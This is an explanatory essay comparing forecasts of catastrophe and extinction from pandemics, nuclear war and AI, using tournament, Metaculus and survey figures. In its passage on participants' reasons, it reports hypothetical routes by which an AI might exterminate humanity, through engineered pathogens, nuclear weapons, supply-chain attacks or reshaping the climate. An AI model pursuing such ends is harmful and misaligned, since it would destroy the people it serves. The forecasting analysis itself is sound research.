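# How likely a catastrophe is to end in human extinction: forecasts for pandemics, nuclear war and AI

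## Catastrophe, extinction and the ratio between them

Researchers who try to forecast the worst disasters usually ask how likely each danger is to kill a large part of humanity, and how likely it is to kill everyone, or so many people that the species would probably die out. The two answers tend to be far apart. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people forecast threats from nuclear weapons, disease, AI and other causes. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. The institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* gives the superforecasters' median forecast as a 4 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by the end of 2100, and a 0.074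 percent chance that they would cause human extinction by then.

The superforecasters' probability of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity is about 54 times their probability of one that kills everyone. Taken at face value, this means they expect about one in 54 such catastrophes to end in extinction. The two figures alone do not explain the gap, which could come from physical facts about nuclear war, such as the number of places no one would bother to bomb, from a general pattern in how disasters vary in size, or from the way people behave when they write down very small probabilities. The explanation matters most for AI. If people would survive a nuclear war because they live on remote islands, that is a poor reason to expect survivors from a catastrophe in which an AI searches for them.

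### Four terms and three test cases

A catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10 percent of humanity within a few years. The tournament's nuclear question used nearly the same threshold, the death of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period by the end of it. It included deaths from the blasts and from a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities dims the sun and crops fail.

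Other researchers use different thresholds. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) notes in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field, that "global catastrophic risk" has no single precise definition, and that one proposal sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The survey *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* also uses 10 million deaths as its threshold for a nuclear catastrophe. That is about 0.12 percent of the people now alive, so a war could meet the survey's threshold with about one-eightieth of the deaths needed to meet the tournament's.

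Near-extinction is the death of almost everyone. In a series of questions about how bad various catastrophes would be, Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, sets the threshold at a 95 percent fall in population. Extinction is the death of all humans, although the tournament also counted any fall in world population to below 5,000 as extinction.

An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Whether an event qualifies depends on how it affects the whole future, so its death toll alone cannot settle the question. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts such outcomes into extinction, a collapse of civilization with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out.

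A plague that killed 30 percent of humanity in two years would show how the terms differ. With some 2.5 billion dead, it would be a catastrophe, but neither near-extinction nor extinction. Whether it was an existential catastrophe would depend on what the survivors achieved over the following centuries. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that if the term refers to value actually lost, nobody living through such an event could be sure that it applied. Her example is a worldwide tyranny that looks permanent but might turn out to be short.

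A war that left 10,000 people alive on a few islands would be a catastrophe and a near-extinction, but not an extinction, even under the tournament's looser rule, because the survivors would number twice its threshold of 5,000. If sickness and bad harvests then reduced them to 4,000 before 2100, the rule would count them as extinct, even if their descendants later repopulated the continents. If they survived but never rebuilt an advanced civilization, the war would have been an existential catastrophe without an extinction. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, thinks that survivors of a complete collapse might well rebuild eventually, and that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why they would not.

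The last case is a permanent world dictatorship that comes to power without killing anyone. It meets none of the definitions that depend on deaths, but Ord and Greaves would both count it as an existential catastrophe if most of the people who ever live had bad lives under it. Greaves also allows that humans could disappear without an existential catastrophe, if whatever replaced them created large numbers of beings with good lives.

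So an estimate of existential risk can't be used as an estimate of extinction risk. It includes futures in which people survive, and may include some in which no catastrophe in the 10 percent sense ever happens. Forecasts of catastrophe and of existential risk often appear in the same table, but dividing one by the other gives a number with no clear meaning.

Near-extinction and extinction would each be the worst event in history, but the philosopher Derek Parfit thought extinction would be much worse. In a thought experiment quoted by Bostrom, he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills 100 percent. Parfit thought most people would see the bigger difference between peace and the 99 percent war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only extinction removes all the generations who might have lived during the billion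 years or so in which the Earth stays habitable. Not everyone accepts this, though the probabilities are worth knowing either way. Greaves points out that Parfit's view fits naturally with theories that add up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, but that it is much less clear what follows from theories that ask how an event affects particular people.

### From two forecasts to one conditional probability

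Anything that kills all of humanity within a few years kills a tenth of humanity on the way. Fast extinctions are therefore a subset of catastrophes, and that is what allows a division. In full, the probability of extinction from a given cause is a sum of two parts:

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction | catastrophe) + P(extinction with no catastrophe)

The vertical bar means "given". If the last term is zero, rearranging gives the conditional extinction probability, the chance that a catastrophe, once it happens, ends in extinction:

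P(extinction | catastrophe) = P(extinction) / P(catastrophe)

For the superforecasters on nuclear war this is 0.074 / 4, or 0.0185: a little under 2 percent, about 1 in 54. The catastrophe-to-extinction ratio is the same fraction turned upside down. (Strictly, the two inputs are medians taken over a group, and no single forecaster need believe in 1 in 54.)

The last term in the sum covers extinctions that happen too slowly to meet the catastrophe threshold. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg describe one such route: a change in the environment that keeps the average number of surviving children below replacement. Humanity could die out that way without ever losing a tenth of its members in five years. Where slow routes matter, simple division overstates the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction. Suppose a tenth of the superforecasters'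 0.074 percent extinction risk came from slow routes. The conditional probability would drop from 1 in 54 to 1 in 60. Even that correction is probably too large for nuclear war, since it is hard to describe a nuclear war that causes extinction but kills no more than a tenth of humanity in the first five years.

The tournament's 2100 deadline has the opposite effect, because it excludes extinctions completed later. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that some extinctions would take hundreds or thousands of years, for instance when a war destroys industrial society and a later disaster kills the weakened survivors. If such a war happened in 2090, it would count as a catastrophe but not, by 2100, as an extinction. The 1 in 54 figure is therefore the chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction by 2100, and the chance that it ever does could be higher.

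Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the same quantity in their formula p = c × g × e, where p is the probability that a given risk causes extinction. The factor c is the chance that the risk causes any catastrophe despite efforts at prevention, and g is the chance that the damage then becomes global despite efforts to respond. The last factor, e, is the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone despite the resilience humanity gets from its spread over the planet, isolated groups and food stores. The product c × g corresponds roughly to the forecast of catastrophe, and e to the conditional extinction probability. On the superforecasters' numbers, a nuclear catastrophe has a 1 in 25 chance of happening despite prevention and response, and if it happens, a 1 in 54 chance of causing extinction.

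Two risks can have the same p even if one is likely but usually survivable and the other is unlikely but nearly always fatal. Halving any of the three factors halves the risk of extinction, so the split helps show where protection would do most good. Food stocks and shelters reduce e, but they do little about a danger for which e is already close to 1 and hard to reduce.

The two schemes match only loosely, because Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define a "global catastrophe" as something severe enough to threaten the future of civilization, without attaching a death toll. This matters because the ratio depends heavily on the threshold for a catastrophe. If a forecaster gives 4 percent to a war that kills at least a tenth of humanity, 1 percent to a war that kills at least half, and 0.074 percent to extinction, her probability of extinction given a catastrophe is 1 in 54 with the first threshold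 and about 1 in 14 with the second, even though her forecasts are the same. Ratios for different dangers are comparable only when the thresholds match.

### The distance in people

About 8.3 billion people are alive today. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of them, the minimum to qualify, would kill 830 million and leave almost 7.5 billion survivors. The tournament's extinction threshold is fewer than 5,000 survivors, a loss of 99.99994 percent and a number about 1.5 million times smaller. Even the 95 percent loss used by Metaculus would leave more than 400 million people, over 80,000 times the tournament's threshold and roughly as many as lived on Earth in the late Middle Ages.

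There are few historical points on this scale, and all of them are near the bottom. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the death toll of the 1918 influenza at 1 to 5 percent of the world's population, based on estimates of 17.4 million to 100 million deaths. Common estimates for the Second World War are 50 to 85 million deaths in a world population of about 2.3 billion, or between 2 and 4 percent. Bostrom observes that neither event makes more than a faint dent in a graph of world population over the last century.

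The Black Death of the fourteenth century is the one event that may have met the threshold for a catastrophe. Historians commonly estimate that it killed 25 to 50 million people in Europe, out of a world population of perhaps 350 to 450 million. That is between 6 and 14 percent, before counting any deaths in Asia and North Africa. Both the death toll and the population are reconstructions, because nobody took a census.

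| Event or threshold | Share of humanity killed | The same share of people today |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million deaths | 0.12% | 10 million |
| 1918 influenza | 1–5% | 80–420 million |
| Second World War | 2–4% | 170–330 million |
| Black Death (Europe only) | 6–14% | 0.5–1.2 billion |
| Catastrophe | 10% | 830 million |
| Near-extinction (Metaculus) | 95% | 7.9 billion |
| Extinction (XPT) | 99.99994% | all but 5,000 |

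Single regions have fared far worse. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90 percent of the indigenous people of the Americas after Europeans arrived. Those deaths came in waves over more than a century, so they do not meet the five-year definition of a catastrophe, and some people survived. For humanity as a whole, recorded history contains at most one borderline catastrophe and nothing worse. Anyone estimating the chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction has to reason from mechanisms, analogies or mathematical models, because there are no past cases to count.

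### Who makes the forecasts

Most of the forecasts come from three groups. Superforecasters are generalists who earned the name in earlier tournaments, mainly on political and economic questions that resolved within a year or so. Domain experts specialize in a field related to the hazard, such as biosecurity, nuclear policy or AI. The domain experts in the tournament typically worked in universities, research laboratories or think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the forecasts. Existential-risk researchers study threats to humanity's survival from any cause. The groups differ greatly in size. 88 superforecasters answered the nuclear extinction question, but only 13 nuclear experts and 14 existential-risk researchers did, so two or three people with unusual views could noticeably shift the median of either smaller group.

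By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, enough for a first check on accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and domain experts scored almost the same, and that both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Individual forecasters did not beat the simple rule of assuming that nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is some reason to prefer group medians to any one person's forecast.

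Both superforecasters and domain experts underestimated progress in AI, but the superforecasters did worse. Across four tests of AI ability, they had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results that AI systems went on to achieve, while the experts had given 24.6 percent. The superforecasters' skill at judging elections and wars evidently did not carry over to a fast-moving technology.

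Expertise in a hazard also may not extend to whether humanity would survive it. A specialist in nuclear policy may know a great deal about how a war could start but very little about whether fishing villages in the South Pacific could feed themselves for ten years afterwards, and the conditional probability of extinction depends on the second kind of question. Existential-risk researchers have thought more than anyone else about how a catastrophe could lead to extinction, but they most likely entered the field because the danger already seemed large to them. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the tournament's strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how high other participants' long-range AI forecasts would be.

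None of these records covers probabilities as small as 0.074 percent. When an event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1 in 1,000 chance and one who gave it a 1 in 100 chance receive almost identical scores, although their conditional extinction probabilities could differ tenfold. The institute also found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-run risk. So far, a good short-range record is therefore little reason to favor either the superforecasters' 1 in 54 or a specialist's higher figure.

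## What forecasters have estimated

The tournament's nuclear experts thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than the superforecasters did, and more likely to kill everyone if one occurred. Their median forecasts were an 8 percent chance of catastrophe and a 0.55 percent chance of extinction by 2100. This implies about one extinction for every 15 catastrophes, compared with one in 54 for the superforecasters. The organizers collected similar pairs of forecasts for natural diseases, engineered diseases and AI. Across all of them, the number of catastrophes per extinction ranges from 3 to more than 500, depending on the hazard and who is forecasting.

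### How the tournament produced its numbers

The XPT ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants first forecast alone. The organizers then put them into online teams, with superforecasters and experts kept separate. Later they merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for another round of debate, after which everyone forecast again. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The teams wrote up their members' arguments, and good explanations could win prizes, so participants had a reason to try to persuade each other. Karger and colleagues report that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views, so the two groups' medians remained apart.

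Forecasts made in 2022 about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the forecasters, so the organizers used a method called reciprocal scoring for every date after 2030. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. Someone who put extinction from AI at 5 percent, but guessed that the superforecasters' median would be below half a percent, would have scored well. The method gives people a reason to think hard about a question that nobody can settle yet, but it rewards them for predicting the group's views, which may be wrong. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, notes that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have spent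 a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

The tournament's questions about extinction from nuclear weapons and from AI had almost the same wording, with deadlines of 2030, 2050 and 2100. Under the rules for the nuclear catastrophe question, an event counted if it would have been extremely unlikely had nuclear weapons not been involved in the year before it. With a rule like that, one disaster can have two causes, so deaths in a nuclear war started by an AI system could reasonably count towards both nuclear weapons and AI.

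The organizers kept questions about the worst disease outcomes out of the main tournament. According to Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, they feared that a long written discussion of how a pathogen could kill everyone would produce dangerous ideas. Participants instead answered these questions in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons. Fourteen biosecurity experts completed the first survey and only seven the second, and the published medians come from the second. The median of seven answers is the fourth-highest, so each of the group's figures is one person's answer, and the figures for catastrophe and extinction may come from different people.

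### The ratio for each hazard

The Forecasting Research Institute published the nuclear medians, Williams published the pathogen medians, and Hadshar published the medians for AI and for natural hazards such as asteroids. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave the totals for all causes in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The forecasts are for events by 2100, and the last two columns were calculated from them by division. Group sizes are the numbers of people who answered the catastrophe question.

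| Cause | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio | Chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters (73) | 1% | 0.0018% | 560 | 0.2% |
| Natural pathogens | Biosecurity experts (7) | 0.85% | 0.01% | 85 | 1.2% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters (73) | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 | 1.3% |
| Engineered pathogens | Biosecurity experts (7) | 3% | 1% | 3 | 33% |
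| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters (88) | 4% | 0.074% | 54 | 1.9% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts (13) | 8% | 0.55% | 15 | 6.9% |
| Nuclear weapons | Existential-risk researchers (15) | 7.24% | 0.7% | 10 | 9.7% |
| Nuclear weapons | Experts on other hazards (45) | 8% | 0.19% | 42 | 2.4% |
| AI | Superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% | 6 | 18% |
| AI | AI experts (30) | 12% | 3% | 4 | 25% |
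| Asteroids, volcanoes and similar | Superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 12 | 8.6% |
| Any cause | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 9 | 11% |
| Any cause | All experts | 20% | 6% | 3 | 30% |

Superforecasters expected fewer than one in 50 catastrophes to end in human extinction for nuclear weapons and for each kind of pathogen, but about one in six for AI. Specialists in each hazard thought a catastrophe was more likely to end in extinction than the superforecasters did. The difference was small for AI but large for engineered pathogens, where biosecurity experts expected one in three catastrophes to kill everyone and superforecasters expected one in 80.

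The groups' extinction forecasts can differ because they disagree about whether the catastrophe will happen, whether anyone would survive it, or both. The biosecurity experts' probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen is 100 times the superforecasters'. The experts thought the catastrophe about four times as likely, and about 27 times as likely to end in extinction if it happened, so the two groups disagree mostly about survival. The AI experts' probability of extinction from AI is about eight times the superforecasters'. These experts thought the catastrophe between five and six times as likely, but only 1.4 times as likely to end in extinction if it happened. Judging by the medians, AI experts and superforecasters disagree mostly about whether an AI catastrophe will happen.

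Nuclear war falls in between. The nuclear experts thought a catastrophe twice as likely as the superforecasters did, and thought such a catastrophe almost four times as likely to end in extinction. The institute suggests that the two groups may disagree more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. The other experts' answers are consistent with this. All three groups of experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe between 7 and 8 percent, but their extinction forecasts ranged from 0.19 percent among experts on other hazards to 0.7 percent among existential-risk researchers.

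Because the ratios differ so much, the ranking of dangers depends on which outcome a reader cares about. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. In the sum of their medians for the separate causes, AI accounts for about a quarter of the catastrophe risk and four-fifths of the extinction risk. (Those separate extinction medians add up to only 0.47 percent, about half of the 1 percent they gave for extinction from any cause. Either they left a lot of room for dangers nobody had named or they did not check that the numbers added up.)

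Participants also forecast a smaller disaster, in which a pathogen kills more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. For an engineered pathogen, the superforecasters put the probability of this at 4 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for killing a tenth of humanity and 0.01 percent for extinction. Their probability falls by a factor of 5 at the first step and 80 at the second. The biosecurity experts' figures were 10.25, 3 and 1 percent, a fall by a factor of about three each time. The superforecasters thought the last survivors would be very hard to kill, while the experts seem not to have thought they would be harder to kill than anyone else.

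The biosecurity experts' other answers give some reason for caution about their ratio of 3. Their median forecast for the number of bioweapon attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, both for attacks by states and for attacks by other groups. That is hard to reconcile with a 3 percent chance of an engineered pathogen killing some 800 million people by 2100, unless most of the danger comes after 2050 or from another source. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates to their estimates of particular routes, or that the experts may have had in mind something the questions missed, such as an AI that releases a pathogen on purpose. She also warns that the organizers recruited some of these experts for their interest in existential risk, so they are unlikely to represent the field. Eight of the original 14 were graduate students.

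### How steady the ratios are

For nuclear weapons and AI, the ratio falls as the deadline moves from 2030 to 2100. For asteroids and volcanoes it rises.

| Cause and group | Ratio by 2030 | Ratio by 2050 | Ratio by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 500 | 183 | 54 |
| Nuclear weapons, nuclear experts | 50 | 28 | 15 |
| AI, superforecasters | 100 | 24 | 6 |
| AI, AI experts | 18 | 5 | 4 |
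| Asteroids, volcanoes and similar, superforecasters | 7 | 11 | 12 |

The ratio falls partly because an earlier deadline leaves less time for a slow extinction to finish. This can't explain much of the drop between 2050 and 2100, though, unless survivors usually held out for decades. The superforecasters may have expected the weapons and AI systems of the later twenty-first century to be deadlier than those of the next few years. That would fit the last row, where the ratio does not fall, since asteroids and volcanoes will be no more dangerous in 2090 than they are now. Another possibility is that the superforecasters used forecasts such as 0.001 percent, their median for nuclear extinction by 2030, just to mean "almost impossible".

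Between the first survey and the last, the superforecasters' probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen fell by about a factor of ten, while their probability of catastrophe stayed in the same range. Their ratio of catastrophe to extinction was therefore probably closer to 10 than to 80 before the tournament. The biosecurity experts' extinction forecast for engineered pathogens rose slightly. For natural pathogens, both groups cut their extinction forecasts about tenfold. Fewer people answered the second survey, so some of these changes may reflect who dropped out.

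Hadshar separates out the AI forecasts of the fifth of each group who were best at predicting other people's forecasts. The 16 superforecasters in this top fifth gave medians of 1.82 percent for an AI catastrophe and 0.088 percent for extinction, a ratio of about 21. The five AI experts gave medians of 3 percent and 0.24 percent, a ratio of 12 or 13. The low ratio for AI is therefore less pronounced among these participants, though five experts is a very small sample, and nobody knows whether skill at predicting others' forecasts goes with accuracy about 2100.

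All the participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the survey after the tournament, the organizers asked for the chance of human extinction if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. They defined it as cheap AI able to replace human labor fully, or something that changes the world as much. The superforecasters' median was 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200. Without assuming that such AI would arrive by 2070, the same people had given a 0.225 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The AI experts gave 6 percent by 2100 and 7 percent by 2200. The organizers asked no matching question about catastrophe, so it is unknown whether the ratio of extinction to catastrophe would also have changed.

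### The reasons participants gave

The institute's staff read the teams' write-ups to find the arguments that came up most often or seemed most important. Some people contributed more than others to the write-ups, so they are only a partial record of what participants thought. Fewer of the arguments concern whether a catastrophe would kill everyone than whether one will happen, but only the arguments about extinction could explain the ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk.

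Much of the debate about nuclear weapons was about how to use history as a starting point. No nuclear catastrophe has ever happened, so most forecasters who looked for a historical rate put it at zero. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years, and some dismissed both as products of an exceptional war. One team said the choice of rate could change the final probability by a factor of ten or more. Forecasters with higher estimates tended to give more weight to close calls such as the Cuban missile crisis. Some listed the known close calls and estimated the probability that each would have ended in war, but this requires a guess about every incident, and some incidents may still be secret.

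As reasons to expect human survival, participants pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere, and that few attackers would bother to target the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. The main argument against survival was nuclear winter. Some forecasters thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. The doubters noted that nobody has been able to test the climate models, and that the results depend on the number, location and season of the explosions. Some also suspected that the research was politically motivated, since many of the researchers have campaigned for arms control. One team answered that it was hard to tell whether the campaigning had influenced the models or the researchers had started campaigning because their results were frightening.

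A forecaster's view of nuclear winter affects the probabilities of both catastrophe and extinction. Many participants thought that only a very large attack on cities or a severe nuclear winter could kill a tenth of humanity. Several ruled out terrorists for that reason, since a terrorist group could hardly get hundreds of weapons. Someone who doubts nuclear winter should therefore give a lower probability of catastrophe, and should reduce the probability of extinction even more, because few explosions would reach the remote places that participants had in mind.

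There are no written reasons for the forecasts on the two extreme pathogen questions. The closest available reasoning is from the debate about a pathogen that kills 1 percent of humanity. For natural diseases, the teams most often used a historical rate of 0.3 to 0.35 percent a year, which implies a 20 to 24 percent chance by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 3.63 percent and the biosecurity experts' was 8.14 percent, so both groups evidently thought the world had become much safer. They mentioned vaccines, antibiotics, disease surveillance and better general health. One team added that many of the worst epidemics came when an old disease reached people with no immunity to it, as smallpox did in the Americas, and that in a well-connected world only a new pathogen could find such a population. But teams also noted that travel spreads disease faster and that older populations are more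 vulnerable.

The arguments about engineered pathogens were mainly about technology and motive. Most teams expected pathogens to become easier to make or modify, and several forecasters thought attack would be easier than defense. But many could not see why a state would want a weapon it cannot aim. Others replied that a country without nuclear weapons might want such a weapon as a deterrent, or that a group might wish to kill everyone. Of these arguments, only the last bears much on extinction, because such a group would choose or design a disease to reach every village on Earth, which would be of no use to a state trying to win a war.

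Participants debated when advanced AI would arrive, whether its goals would match human ones, and whether people would put it in charge of important systems. The skeptics' main argument for human survival was similar to the one about nuclear war: millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. The skeptics also thought killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically and expected people to defend themselves. Participants who gave higher estimates replied that an AI could use engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains, tiny robots or technology that nobody has invented yet.

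They also described ways in which everyone might die without an AI ever hunting for survivors. An AI might use up resources that people need to live, or change the environment to suit its machines, such as by cooling the planet until humans could no longer live there. In either case, living on a remote island would give no protection. The superforecasters heard these arguments and still put the probability of extinction from AI at only 0.38 percent. But they gave an AI catastrophe an 18 percent chance of ending in extinction, about ten times their figure for nuclear war, so they cannot have expected remoteness to protect people nearly as much from AI.

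### The same comparison in 2008 and on Metaculus

Fourteen years before the tournament, people at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford filled in an informal questionnaire about disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports their median estimates of the chances of a million deaths, a billion deaths and human extinction. A billion people were then about 15 percent of humanity, so the billion-death threshold is somewhat stricter than the tournament's. For nuclear war, the medians were 10 percent for a billion deaths and 1 percent for extinction. For the worst engineered pandemic they were 10 and 2 percent, and for the worst natural pandemic 5 and 0.05 percent. For superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, both medians were 5 percent.

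The equal figures for AI suggest that the typical respondent thought an AI that killed a billion people would kill everyone. The median for a million deaths from AI was higher, at 10 percent, which left some room for a smaller catastrophe. Molecular nanotechnology weapons, which also did not yet exist, had a low ratio too, with 10 percent for a billion deaths and 5 percent for extinction. Nuclear terrorism had a much higher ratio, at 33.

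Sandberg and Bostrom ask readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, which would raise the medians if some of those blanks meant zero. The respondents were also attending a conference on global catastrophe, so they were probably more worried than most people. But they gave natural pandemics a ratio of 100, so they did not assume that every disaster would end in extinction.

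Metaculus users have answered comparable questions since 2018 in the Ragnarök series. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post by the person who developed the series, gives the forecasts as of September 24, 2023, with more weight on users who have better records. The series uses the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe and defines near-extinction as a 95 percent loss of population within 25 years, which is long enough to include slow deaths from hunger or disorder. For nuclear war, the forecasts were 2.86 percent for a catastrophe and 0.06 percent for near-extinction. The corresponding figures were 1.52 and 0.07 percent for engineered pathogens, and 6.16 and 3.39 percent for AI.

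| Cause | XPT superforecasters | XPT domain experts | Sandberg and Bostrom | Metaculus, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the lesser disaster | 10% of humanity | 10% of humanity | 1 billion deaths | 10% of humanity |
| Threshold for the worse disaster | Fewer than 5,000 alive | Fewer than 5,000 alive | Extinction | 95% of humanity |
| Natural pandemic | 560 | 85 | 100 | no figure |
| Engineered pandemic | 80 | 3 | 5 | 22 |
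| Nuclear war | 54 | 15 | 10 | 48 |
| AI | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1.8 |

Natural pandemics have the highest ratio in every column that includes them. AI has the lowest in every column except the domain experts', where the ratio for engineered pathogens is slightly lower. The rough order is therefore the same across 15 years and three ways of collecting forecasts. The Metaculus ratios would be higher if the site had asked about true extinction, because a 95 percent loss of population is easier to reach. Its users' ratio for nuclear war is still close to the superforecasters', which means that they thought even a 95 percent loss very unlikely.

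The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters were not independent. The document that set out the XPT's nuclear catastrophe question listed earlier estimates, including Oxford's 10 percent and 1 percent, so participants could see a ratio of 10 before giving their own forecasts. The existential-risk researchers' ratio was almost exactly 10, though the superforecasters' was far from it.

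Metaculus also asks for the conditional probability directly. In its *Ragnarök Question Series*, 166 forecasters gave a 7 percent chance that a global biological catastrophe, if one occurred, would kill at least 95 percent of humanity. The 2023 forecasts imply a similar figure for engineered pathogens, a little under 5 percent. For AI, the direct forecast is 22 percent, while the 2023 forecasts imply 55 percent. Part of that difference may be because Metaculus does not weight users by their record when it calculates the public figure for an open question. Opinions may also have changed between the two dates.

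Two more questions on the site help show what could have changed. Metaculus users gave a 30 percent chance that the population would fall by at least 10 percent within some five-year period before 2100, and a 37 percent chance that a global catastrophe, if one came, would be due to AI. Multiplying these gives about an 11 percent chance of an AI catastrophe. Multiplying that by the 22 percent from the direct question gives about a 2.4 percent chance of near-extinction. Compared with the 2023 forecasts, catastrophe is almost twice as likely and near-extinction somewhat less likely. These estimates are rough because the figures come from different days and different sets of users, but they show how the ratio of catastrophe to near-extinction can rise from 1.8 to 4.5 with only a modest change in the probability of near-extinction.

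Metaculus' nuclear forecasts are harder to reconcile. On *If there's a nuclear conflict involving >1,000 detonations, will humanity be extinct*, 57 forecasters gave a 4 percent chance of extinction within 50 years of such a war. On related questions, forecasters gave a 57 percent chance that more than 4 billion people would die within ten years, and a 37 percent chance that fewer than 400 million would be alive after 50 years. By these estimates, losing around 95 percent or more of the population is about nine times as likely as extinction. Near-extinction forecasts are therefore a poor substitute for extinction forecasts when calculating the ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk.

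The 37 percent also conflicts with the Ragnarök series, where only about 2 percent of nuclear catastrophes lead to a 95 percent loss. Both could be true if no more than about one nuclear catastrophe in 18 involved over 1,000 explosions, but that is hard to believe given how many weapons it would probably take to kill a tenth of humanity. The difference between 25 and 50 years might explain a little of the discrepancy. More likely, small groups answered the questions separately and nobody reconciled their answers.

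Users have little reason to make their forecasts agree. One user, partly joking, commented on a long-range question that the best way to collect points is to give extinction the lowest possible probability, because nobody will care about the score if it happens. Another replied that anyone answering would almost certainly be dead or past caring about points by 2100, so even a slight wish to be accurate should matter more.

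### Estimates with other thresholds

The best-known probabilities in this field come from Ord's *The Precipice*. He put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 at 10 percent from AI, 3.3 percent from engineered pathogens, 0.1 percent from nuclear war and 0.01 percent from natural pathogens, with a total risk of about one in six. These figures can't go into the table of ratios because they include outcomes with survivors and have a later deadline. Ord's 3.3 percent is about four times the superforecasters' 0.8 percent for an engineered catastrophe, so combining the two would imply that engineered pathogens are more likely to destroy humanity's future than to kill a tenth of humanity.

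Ord's figures are still useful for comparing dangers. He thinks engineered pathogens are 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' figure for AI was five times theirs for nuclear war. Ord's broader definition of catastrophe could explain part of the difference on AI, since it is easy to imagine people surviving but no longer being in control. It explains much less of the reversal between pathogens and nuclear war, since either could ruin civilization permanently.

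The institute's later work on AI also groups extinction with outcomes that leave survivors. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a study of 22 people, some very worried about AI and some skeptical. The worried group put this combined risk by 2100 at 25 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.1 percent. The two sides barely converged, though participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the project.

Both sides were then asked for the probability, over the next 1,000 years, of either extinction caused by AI or a fall in population of at least half together with a large drop in human well-being. The worried group gave 40 percent and the skeptics 30 percent, so most of their disagreement was about timing. We can't tell from these figures how likely a catastrophe is to end in extinction, because a skeptic who gave 30 percent might have assigned almost all of it to extinction or almost none.

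Recent forecasts of nuclear and biological risk use much lower death thresholds. In a 2024 survey, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median was 5 percent among experts and 1 percent among superforecasters. Superforecasters in the XPT had given a higher probability, 1.83 percent by 2050, to a war that killed a tenth of humanity, about 80 times as many people. The extra five years cannot explain the difference, because a war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the lower threshold should always have the higher probability. The surveys were two years apart and had different superforecasters, but the mismatch suggests that 4 percent, the figure behind the ratio of 54, could easily have been lower with other forecasters or another questionnaire.

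For disease, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* collected forecasts from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic, by accident or on purpose, that killed 100,000. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The experts did not expect such abilities until 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model matched such a team within months of the survey.

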